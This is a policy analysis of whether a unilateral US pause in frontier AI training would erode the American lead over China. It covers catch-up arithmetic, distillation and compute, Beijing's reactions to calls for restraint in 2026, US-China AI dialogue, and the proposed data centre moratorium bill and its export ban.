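| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Lead after a six-month stop | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 month | 7.0 months |
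| 20% | 1.5 months | 7.8 months |
| 50% | 2.1 months | 9.7 months |
| 80% | 2.7 months | 14.1 months |

How much China depends on American models therefore makes little difference to a six-month pause, since the American lead falls to between one and three months in every row. The four-month lead in the earlier table assumes that r falls to 0.5 on the first day, which would probably happen only if Washington also cut off access to existing models. In a year-long pause, how much China depends on American models determines whether the United States is still ahead at the end.

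In Gan's main example, a follower that is six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The 12 months is an input to the model, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the model, catching up would take that long only if 81% of the follower's progress at the start came from diffusion.

That implies that the follower's own research would advance at only 13% of the leader's full speed. Gan also assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute should advance at about 25%. In one of Gan's variations, the figure is 27% and the follower catches up in 9.1 months. That seems a better guess for China than 12 months, if the Institute for Progress is right about compute.

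### Slowing down without stopping

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and keep its lead, and that this strengthens the case for regulating without an agreement with China. This conclusion applies to two measures, both milder than a full pause.

The first measure limits what companies can use, such as compute or AI that automates AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase much of the lead, but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. A company that gives up half its compute would lose much less than half its capability.

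The Institute for Progress scale allows a rough check of ChinaTalk's conclusion. If American companies gave up half their compute for frontier development, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold, and their lead from compute alone would eventually fall from 13 months to 9.75. That lead would shrink to 3.25 months if rivals still made up 6.5 months through distillation, or to about 4.9 months if they made up half the lead. If the companies gave up three-quarters of that compute, the lead from compute alone would eventually fall to 6.5 months, and distillation would reduce it to zero under the first assumption or 3.25 months under the second. ChinaTalk's conclusion looks fairly safe for a cut of a half, but a cut of three-quarters could eliminate the whole lead.

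The second measure lets companies keep training but requires them to test new models for longer before release. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. If each release came six months later, Chinese companies that depend completely on public American models would stay seven months behind those models, and the lead inside American laboratories would grow from nine months to 15. If Chinese companies don't depend on American models at all, the internal lead would stay at nine months, but they would be only one month behind what the American public can buy. The Institute for Progress estimate falls somewhere in between, since China's own compute should keep it from falling much more than 13 months behind.

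*America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that coordination among American laboratories could slow frontier progress while preserving the American lead, but calls this speculation. Delaying releases does much less than a pause to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because companies keep developing more capable models internally.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress want to extend the American lead to buy time for managing risks, but say they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the downsides.

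### Reasons to expect a faster rival

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the writer Aqib Zakaria said Kimi K3 and the earlier GLM-5.2 had ended many Americans' illusion that the United States was pulling away. Sacks said Kimi K3 showed that the United States couldn't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV.

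Kimi K3 shows that China can follow quickly, which the drafting theory also predicts. A Chinese model that moved well beyond every American one would be stronger evidence against the theory. The next test may be how soon China matches Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed Washington in the spring of 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu AI predicted a match before the end of the year, while the think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027. The administration was already struggling with how to respond to Mythos in April, so the February date would mean a gap of at least ten months.

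Some observers doubt that distillation matters as much as the Institute for Progress thinks. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distillation is useful early in training but is far from the main source of Chinese progress, and that Chinese laboratories would not suffer massively without it. Beren points out that American companies also learn by imitation, since they pay people to produce examples for their models. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* agrees that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and points to Chinese innovations that American researchers recognise.

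If these doubters are right, something else must explain how Chinese companies stay within seven months of the frontier on a sixteenth of the compute. They might use chips more efficiently, or compute might matter less than the institute assumes. ChinaTalk isn't convinced by the efficiency explanation, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and should find more improvements. But if either explanation is correct, r would stay close to 1 during an American pause and might not fall much at the frontier. A seven-month lead would then last about seven months.

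American companies have recently begun restricting distillation, which offers a rough test of how much it helps Chinese developers keep up. Anthropic says that new safeguards have reduced the data available to distillers by 90–99%, although it doesn't expect the effect to last. If distillation is worth half the lead, Chinese models should fall further behind in the coming months, as Tom's Hardware expects. But it will be hard to tell how much of any slowdown is due to the safeguards, because the U.S. Department of Commerce has also tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed releases because it has fewer chips.

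Curbing distillation would lengthen the American lead, but a pause would then slow Chinese companies less, because they would already be advancing without American models. Washington could start a pause with a lead of perhaps 13 months and r close to 1, or with a lead of seven months and a somewhat lower r, but it couldn't count on having both the longer lead and the lower r.

China could in principle speed up during a pause, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several of its supposed advantages wouldn't help it do so. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity is useless for training without advanced chips, which Chinese companies lack. Its government can collect enormous amounts of personal data, but recent progress depends more on specialised training data, and China's industry for producing that is at an early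 stage. Qian also thinks any loss of researchers would be too small to matter during a slowdown.

Chinese chip production is a more serious concern over several years. Huawei's AI chips are entering mass production, according to AI Central, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on them. But according to 80,000 Hours, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and American chips will still supply about two-thirds of China's compute at the end of 2027. A six-month pause would end long before Huawei could do much to change this.

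A pause of many years might give China time to catch up. CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* expects export controls to give American companies only a handful of years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that strict controls on chip-making equipment could delay China's chip independence until the late 2030s, but concedes that China will be in a strong position if the decisive AI advances come only in the 2030s. A long pause would push those advances back towards the years when China has its own chips.

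### Chips that pile up during a pause

A ban on training wouldn't stop companies from installing new chips. Gan shows that this becomes dangerous if China joins the pause, because a country that later resumed training in secret would have far more compute than it had when the pause began.

In the main example, compute doubles every six months and both countries stop with China six months behind. If China broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the frozen American frontier. It would need 8.6 months if it waited a year, and 5.7 if it waited two. China's models would stay equally far behind during the wait, so anyone who watched only the models would miss that China could catch up faster. With the stronger follower from Gan's variation, the three catch-up times are 9.1, 5.9 and 3.6 months.

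Inspectors would therefore have to work faster as the pause went on. If they took ten months to find a secret programme, they would catch it in time if it began at the start of the agreement, but too late if it began a year in. With Gan's illustrative costs and benefits, the inspections needed to deter cheating become too expensive for the two countries after about 19 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends that limit to about 25 months, because it makes the agreement more valuable to them.

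The leader would accumulate chips during the pause too, which could let it recover ground quickly afterward. In another of Gan's calculations, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower races and overtakes it. The leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, less than four months after resuming. At the assumed growth rate, it would have 64 times its original compute when the pause ended.

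That result depends on Gan's weak follower, whose own research is slow once it has nobody to learn from. It also assumes that American companies keep buying chips at full speed for three years while the law forbids using them for frontier training. The companies could use many of the chips to serve customers, but investors might well pay for fewer. If the pause slowed American chip purchases, the leader would lose part of its ability to catch up again.

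### When a few months could be decisive

A seven-month lead matters more if AI progress is accelerating. CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distil, just as AI is approaching the point where it could speed up AI research. The Chinese company MiniMax already claims that one of its models helped with its own training.

In Gan's model, progress accelerates on the way from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half of that distance and three months to cover the second. Near the end, a three-month lead would therefore equal all the progress the rival had made since the start.

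The possibility of automated research also weakens the argument that China would slow down once it reached the level where the United States had stopped. If the United States paused just after its models had learned to do most AI research, China could reach the same level and then use its own models for that research, so it would no longer need American models to learn from. It would still need chips, since Somala argues in *Ban the H20* that automated research makes the compute for running models a driver of progress, as well as the compute for training them. China's chip shortage would limit how many automated researchers it could run.

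The timing of a slowdown might therefore matter as much as its length. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the United States alone pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, the chance falls to 29%, nearly as low as the 27% for a mutual pause of the same length. Both figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. If American rules instead slow development mainly in the last, fastest stage, the chance of catastrophe rises. It reaches 97% under a rule that caps the monthly risk from American AI, because the less careful follower catches up when the systems are most dangerous.

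## How Beijing reads American restraint

Whether China would match an American pause or use it to catch up depends partly on why Chinese leaders thought the United States had paused. They have never had to judge such a pause, so the closest evidence is how Chinese officials, newspapers and scholars responded in September 2026, when Amodei and the heads of other American AI companies called for slower development.

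### The reaction in September

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. Two days later the foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI well, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He added that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development" of AI.

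Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. He was answering a question about an essay that called for slower progress and for continued limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that the essay also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world. Guo's answer therefore can't show how Beijing would react to American restraint without those limits and that warning. A ministry statement is also much better evidence of what the government wants foreigners to hear than of what it would do.

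Chinese officials were already complaining that the United States was trying to hold China back. In April, Guo had called American accusations about the intellectual property of AI laboratories "utterly groundless" and urged Washington to stop "technological coercion", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). On the day Amodei's essay appeared, a top Chinese security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

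The state-run Global Times went further than the ministry. It said in an editorial that Amodei's essay was full of provisions for containing China and amounted to a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The Korea Times traces that phrase to the editorial, though TechRadar attributed it to Beijing. The editorial shows which interpretation the authorities are happy to spread, but it doesn't commit the government, and a ministry that wanted to negotiate could easily ignore it.

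The newspaper also interviewed three experts, and Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) reprinted their comments. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, said a country that finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to do it while it kept going. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the warnings about runaway AI a story that protects investors and a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge spending had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, said Americans assume other countries will treat them the way they would treat other countries.

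The Global Times chose these three, and none of them specialises in AI safety, so we can't infer from their views what Chinese experts in general believe. Their arguments are still useful because an American pause would undermine some of them but not others. Ma's prediction would be wrong if the law required American companies to stop training while Chinese companies could continue. Li's suspicion would remain plausible, since a company that had overspent on AI might welcome a legal reason to stop.

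### Scholars who see a shared danger

Some well-connected Chinese scholars describe the risks differently. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. CISS has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with Brookings since 2019. In the CISS collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao writes that many experts on both sides have similar concerns about where AI is heading, and that the talks have covered loss of control as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries could come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors.

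Both want exchanges about risk assessment, testing and serious incidents, but neither proposes that China stop training models. Sun says weak trust and the difficulty of verification are obstacles to more ambitious arms control.

In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) explains why agreement about danger hasn't led to much cooperation. She writes that people in China widely believe American talk of security hides an intent to contain their country, so each side judges any proposal first by whether it would benefit the other. She also says that Western governments often expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, whereas Chinese officials more commonly treat trust as a precondition for cooperation. On sensitive technologies, these officials often think that formal cooperation without trust carries more risk than benefit.

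If she is right, Osgood's strategy of small unilateral gestures would work less well on Beijing than on a government that shared his view of trust. An American pause has the advantage that it can begin without Chinese trust, but China would probably hesitate to match it if that meant admitting inspectors.

These essays show that Chinese academics can discuss loss of control openly and that some take it seriously. CISS published the collection in English, presumably partly for foreign readers, so it may present the more agreeable side of the Chinese debate. The essays don't show how many officials share the concern. Xi Jinping has used some of the same language. He told Trump at the White House in September that the two countries had "even more reasons to cooperate" on AI than to compete, and that humans should keep control of it, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision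 of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026).

### China's rules for its own companies

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes its rules as the most extensive and detailed in the world. Developers must register their models and have them tested, and experts from industry, universities and government write technical standards. The early rules mostly protected the state's control over online information. Later ones cover companion chatbots and the labeling of AI-generated content, and regulators are now working on safeguards for AI agents.

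Beijing can restrain its AI companies when it wants to. If it decided to match an American pause, it would already have a register of models and officials used to supervising developers. But China's existing AI rules limit models' output and how companies offer them to the public. Sheehan says the rules didn't dramatically slow innovation, and that technical research on the safety of frontier models is newer in China than in the United States. The rules suggest that Beijing could impose a halt, but they provide hardly any evidence that it wants to.

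### What the official dialogue had produced by December

Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. The first round took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced they would hold another round in November and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

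Washington and Beijing used different names for their talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House text about a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a Chinese one about an "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American wording doesn't mean that the talks are about artificial superintelligence (ASI).

For an incident channel to work, each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, the analyst Paul Triolo told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Triolo said the two governments would then have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one notifies the other. In early November, Bessent also said he expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*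 (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend a principle that Xi and President Biden accepted for nuclear weapons in 2024, and Sun had recommended such an extension in June. Trump said he and Xi would also create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

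The Chinese account is less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for better coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It mentions neither the military agreement nor the joint mechanisms. Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Press coverage up to 21 November doesn't report that the separate November round of the dialogue took place.

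None of this limits what either country may train. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most that present relations allow. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The dialogue could still be useful during a pause, because Washington could explain its reasons in private and Beijing could ask about them.

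### Why protecting the lead weakens the message

Supporters of a pause often want to combine it with export controls and measures against distillation. The difficulty with this combination can be set out in four premises:

1. A pause is less dangerous for the United States if China advances slowly during it.
2. Export controls and measures against distillation slow China down.
3. Beijing regards those measures as an attempt to keep China behind.
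4. If a pause comes together with such measures, Beijing will suspect that it has the same purpose.

If all four are true, the measures that make a pause safer also make it less convincing.

The arithmetic of catching up supports the first premise. The second is likely, although nobody knows how large the effect is, and there is plenty of evidence for the third. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the U.S. Department of Commerce tightened rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry expressed strong dissatisfaction and threatened countermeasures. Trump evidently understands that China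 takes such rules as a message. When asked about differences within his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there."

The fourth premise is less certain, because a pause reduces the American lead and a state that only wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to adopt one. Suppose the lead is seven months, a pause would last six, and controls would halve China's pace during that time. (The halving is an invented figure.) The lead after six months would then be:

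| | Without the controls | With the controls |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps training | 7 months | 10 months |
| United States pauses | 1 month | 4 months |

Pausing shortens the lead by six months in both columns. If the controls were already in force and would stay in force, they don't reduce what the United States gives up by pausing. If Washington introduced them along with the pause, Beijing would compare the seven-month lead the United States could have kept under the old rules with the four months it has now. The sacrifice would then look like three months instead of six. A pause soon after a new round of controls could easily make the same impression.

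Even long-standing controls somewhat weaken the signal a pause sends. A government that wanted to dominate China would be more willing to let its lead shrink from ten months to four than from seven to one, because it would still be comfortably ahead when the pause ended.

Beijing's suspicion of American motives could also keep it from taking an American halt as evidence that AI is dangerous. Li Yong already treats warnings about runaway AI as a cover for commercial interests. His explanation becomes easier to believe each time Chinese officials hear those warnings in the same speech as a demand for chip controls. A legal halt would be harder to dismiss than an essay because it would cost American companies money.

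### Could controls bring China to the table?

One reply is that export controls help a pause succeed, because China would have to negotiate to get them lifted. This assumes that Beijing wants American chips badly enough to restrain its own AI development in exchange.

The evidence is mixed on how much the Chinese government wants American chips. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence, but Bessent said in November that there had been few Chinese orders. In April Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, testified to a commission set up by Congress that China had not yet bought any of the chips allowed under looser American rules (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). He thinks Chinese policy is to build up domestic chipmakers even if that means shortages in the near term. Chinese companies seem keener than their government,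 since they have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips. The threat of countermeasures in November suggests that the government does care about access to the best chips through foreign data centres. It might bargain for that access even if it has little interest in buying an older chip such as the H200.

Washington would also have to be willing to give something up. Trump suggested in November that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. An offer on those terms would be worth little to a country giving up progress now.

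Sheehan opposes any such trade. He argues that making AI safe requires a sustained desire to solve the problem, which a government making a half-hearted concession wouldn't have. His objection applies better to safety research than to a halt in training, because a company can stop a training run without caring about safety. But a government that stopped only to get chips would have a strong incentive to resume in secret once they arrived, with more computing power than before.

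A bargain of this kind could be worth making, but China would be agreeing in exchange for something it wants, so the deal wouldn't show that American restraint had persuaded it of anything. If China wants chips, Washington could offer them without pausing first.

### Can Washington send two messages at once?

Another reply is that Beijing can tell competition and safety apart, and events in 2026 give this some support. A few days before Amodei's essay, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, but the two governments still announced their AI dialogue later that month. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the new chip rule, and China's official account of the meeting didn't mention chips. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI.

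But these agreements require neither country to give up any capability. Both can set up a hotline and keep a human in charge of major military operations while training models as fast as they like. A pause is much harder to separate from export controls, because both change the gap between the two countries' models, and Xiao says each side looks first at this kind of advantage. The AI talks also began as part of the trade negotiations, so some of the same officials may handle both AI and trade.

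American officials and executives make the separation harder by delivering both messages together. Amodei asked for a slowdown and tighter limits on China in the same essay. Bessent, in the interview where he praised the military agreement, said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Washington could be more careful during a pause, for example by justifying older controls separately and postponing new ones. But it couldn't stop members of Congress and company executives from telling voters, in speeches Chinese diplomats would also read, that the pause was safe because China would stay behind.

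### What Beijing wants from AI

Lohn thinks it is a mistake to assume, as the argument so far has, that China wants the same thing as the United States and is only further from getting it. He told the commission that American companies are racing to build the most capable AI, whatever it costs, in the hope of creating AGI that improves itself, while China is racing to get its AI widely used. Chinese companies offer free models that are good enough for many purposes and cheaper to develop, and even large American companies use them.

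In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng argues for much the same approach. He thinks the United States is pursuing a technological "singularity" that may never come and that its AI bubble will burst. He wants China to concentrate on specialised systems that bring practical returns, and to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, writes in her introduction to the essay that China's leadership so far seems to prefer this more pragmatic course.

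If this describes Chinese policy, Beijing might not exploit an American pause as fully as critics of such a pause fear. Chinese companies would probably still catch up with the last American models, because better models help them win customers. They might then use their scarce chips to serve those customers rather than make an expensive attempt to surpass the American models.

The same priorities would give China little reason to match the pause. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a follower that minds losing less is more willing to stop, but a government that doubts ASI is coming will also see little danger in continuing. In Di's view, Americans who stopped frontier training would be giving up a bad investment, so Chinese officials who agreed with him wouldn't see the pause as a sacrifice or a warning. A pause would also help China in the race Lohn describes, because American companies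 would have no better models to offer while free Chinese models improved.

Chinese aims may not be so modest. A country short of chips has to concentrate on cheap and practical AI even if it would prefer otherwise, and its aims could grow once the frontier stood still and was easier to reach. Arcesati says Xi has his own almost messianic belief that AI can solve the country's problems. Lu Chuanying, another contributor to the CISS collection, calls AGI an issue of "paramount strategic importance". Lohn himself says that China has more reason to steal American models now that the best ones give an advantage in cyber operations. His testimony predates the release of Kimi K3 in July.

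Treating China as a single actor is also misleading. The government may want wide adoption while some Chinese companies want the best model in the world. During an American pause, those companies' actions would depend on how many chips they had and whether Beijing told them to stop.

### Would Washington believe a Chinese pause?

If Beijing stopped frontier training first and invited the United States to follow, American officials would doubt Beijing for most of the reasons Chinese officials doubt Washington, and for some others.

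Lohn recalls the optimism after Xi and President Obama met in 2015, when it seemed that China might agree not to use cyberespionage for commercial gain. He says he now hears less optimism about such restraint. Sheehan writes that if Chinese officials claim to take a risk "very seriously" and to be testing for it, Americans can't simply take their word for it. He thinks long technical conversations would show whether the Chinese side had really thought about the problem, but wouldn't guarantee that it would act.

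Washington could also attribute a Chinese halt to weakness. Some Chinese companies have already delayed models because they are short of chips, so a few months without new releases would look much the same whether or not Beijing had ordered a halt. The Reagan administration faced a similar question when Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing while the Soviet economy was in trouble, and the United States kept testing. If China asked for looser chip controls in return for a halt, many Americans would conclude that the controls were working and should stay.

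A follower also risks less by pausing than a leader does. If China paused, it would fall further behind, but American companies would meanwhile produce better models for it to copy. An insincere Chinese government could therefore catch up partway afterwards, while an American government that paused would have no one ahead of it to learn from. So a Chinese pause would be weaker evidence of good intentions than an American one of the same length.

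Checking a Chinese halt from outside would be hard. China's government has more power over its companies than the American government does, but foreigners are less likely to learn of a violation from a lawsuit, a newspaper or an employee who resigns in protest. Training could continue in secret, as some bitcoin mining apparently did after China's ban in 2021. Washington would probably want inspectors in Chinese data centres before responding, but if Xiao is right about how Chinese officials think, Beijing would want to trust Washington before letting them in.

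## Pauses with conditions attached

A pause can come with terms, such as a date for resuming training, a demand that rivals do something first, or a penalty for those that refuse. These terms can limit how much of its lead a country loses by pausing alone. They can also make the pause less convincing, because a government that can easily change course gives up less by pausing.

### What the data centre bill would halt

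A conditional measure is already before Congress, although it would halt construction, not training. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres from the day it became law, including work on half-finished sites. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can take at least 20 kilowatts each. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June, has the same terms.

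Neither version defines "upgrading". If it includes putting new chips into an existing building, American compute would almost stop growing. If it means only extending the building or its power supply, companies could keep replacing old chips with faster ones. The definition of a data centre includes equipment such as server racks, which favours the stricter reading.

The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) calls the prohibition temporary, but the bill has no end date. Congress would first have to pass laws that achieve three things:

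- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centres don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, they create union jobs, and local communities can reject them.

One of those laws would also have to state explicitly that the moratorium is over. None of the listed conditions depends on what other countries do, so the moratorium would continue whether China stopped building data centres or built them twice as fast.

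These conditions make the bill a poor signal to Beijing. Its findings quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out", but a Chinese official could just as easily read the bill as a law about jobs and electricity prices. Public opinion supports that reading. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* cites a September poll in which 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans opposed new data centres in their communities. Opposition this broad would make the moratorium harder to repeal, but it would also give a government with no interest in restraint domestic reasons to sign it.

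### The export ban

To address leakage, the bill would ban exports of AI hardware to any country without laws comparable to the ones on the list. The Secretary of Commerce would have to block shipments of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says this would stop a global race to build "an AI that destroys the planet".

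Rough arithmetic shows how much the construction halt depends on this ban. Call the world's present AI compute 100 units, of which the United States has 72. If total compute would normally grow 3.3-fold in a year, as it has recently, that would add 230 units of new chips. Without the bill, the United States would get 78% of them if its share of new chips stayed at its level from the first half of 2026. The table assumes the strict reading of "upgrading".

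| After one year | American compute | Compute elsewhere | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bill | 251 | 79 | 76% |
| Construction halt, all new chips go abroad | 72 | 258 | 22% |
| Construction halt and a watertight export ban | 72 | 37 | 66% |

The second row is an extreme case, because other countries couldn't build enough data centres in a year to hold all those chips. The third assumes that Chinese factories add 4% as much compute as the ban holds back, roughly the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's. With a watertight ban, US compute would stop growing during the halt, but the US share would fall by only about ten percentage points. Without such a ban, the United States could lose its majority of the world's compute fairly quickly.

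The ban has at least two gaps. It covers hardware, so other rules would have to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in existing data centres. It also applies only to equipment for use in AI data centres or in training and running models, so it leaves out chipmaking machines. The United States already restricts those machines, but the bill would do nothing more to slow China's own chip production.

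It would also hit allies. Hardly any country has laws that let communities veto data centres and guarantee union jobs in them, so a Secretary of Commerce who applied the test strictly could cut off Britain and Japan as well as China. The United States would also fail the test when the moratorium began, since the moratorium exists because Congress hasn't passed such laws.

The export ban is meant to contain leakage and give other countries a reason to follow, but it rewards a particular kind of domestic regulation rather than a reciprocal pause. A country that passed comparable laws would qualify for chips even if it kept building data centres and training models. A country that halted all frontier training without passing those laws would get no chips. China already requires companies to register and test models, which might meet some of the conditions, but Beijing seems unlikely to give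 villages a veto over data centres.

The reward may also disappear for China before the bill gets a vote. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers of both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One candidate, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. If that passed, China would have little to gain by meeting the moratorium's conditions, because the Act would still deny it the best chips. The offer would then be an incentive mainly for countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which want American chips and aren't close to the frontier.

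### Where the bill stands

Neither version had left committee by the latest reports. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows the House bill, H.R. 9442, before the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees, with 15 Democratic sponsors, five more than when it was introduced. The Senate version, S. 4214, has been with the Commerce Committee since March. Both will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce them.

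The bill will have more support in the next Congress. On 17 November, after the midterm elections, a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for its passage, as Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports. One was Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor. In July, Frank Pallone, who may become chair of Energy and Commerce, had threatened a nationwide moratorium if Democrats won the House, according to Siegel's *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (2026). His position was that construction should halt unless AI has guardrails, so he may value the moratorium mostly as a threat.

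The bill still seems to lack the votes to become law. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, could veto this one. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and up to 290 representatives. Fear of restrictions such as construction pauses nonetheless contributed to a large sell-off in AI shares after the elections, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*, which relays The Guardian.

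### ControlAI's objection

Some of the people most worried about superintelligence oppose the bill's central idea. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour argue that a ban on new data centres would leave companies free to use the ones they have. Companies would instead spend their money and talent on better algorithms, which could let existing data centres run ever more powerful models. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that training the early language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000, while an equivalent now costs about $73 to train.

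That comparison overstates what algorithms alone could do during a construction ban. It is measured in dollars, so it includes the effect of cheaper and faster chips, which the ban would partly cut off. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas for better algorithms. But the basic point is right, because progress would slow only gradually as the chip shortage took effect.

Leahy and Alfour also call the ban "unilateral disarmament" and say it relies on a "leap of faith" that other countries will reciprocate. They warn that companies could build in the United Arab Emirates or China instead, but they don't discuss the bill's export ban, which is meant to prevent that. They prefer international agreements whose terms take effect only after enough countries have joined. This removes the risk that a country will restrain itself alone, but signing no longer signals restraint, because a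 country loses nothing by signing an agreement that may never take effect.

Leahy and Alfour make an exception for superintelligence. They think it is good for a country to ban it even if no other country does, because a system nobody can control threatens the country that builds it. They object to giving up compute and existing AI systems, which have many other uses. The second Sanders bill, written with Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI until federal rules are in place (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Leahy and Alfour's argument supports the permanent ban but counts against much of the temporary pause.

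### A pause that lapses unless rivals match it

Congress could instead ban frontier training for six months and let the ban expire unless China had stopped too. This would limit how much of its lead the United States could lose. If it started seven months ahead and its rival kept its usual pace, it would still be about a month ahead when the ban ended. Resuming would break no promise, since everyone would have known the terms, so the United States could make a similar offer again.

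However, a rival can simply wait for the law to expire, and if it intends to overtake, it knows from the deadline how long it has. A rival willing to cooperate would have to decide before it had good evidence that the pause was sincere, because a pause becomes believable only after the pausing country has lost months of its lead, and by then the law is about to expire. The rival would also have to prove within the six months that it had stopped training, which could require inspections that nobody has yet arranged. Allowing a short extension once talks on inspection had begun would ease this problem, but it would increase the lead that the pausing country could lose.

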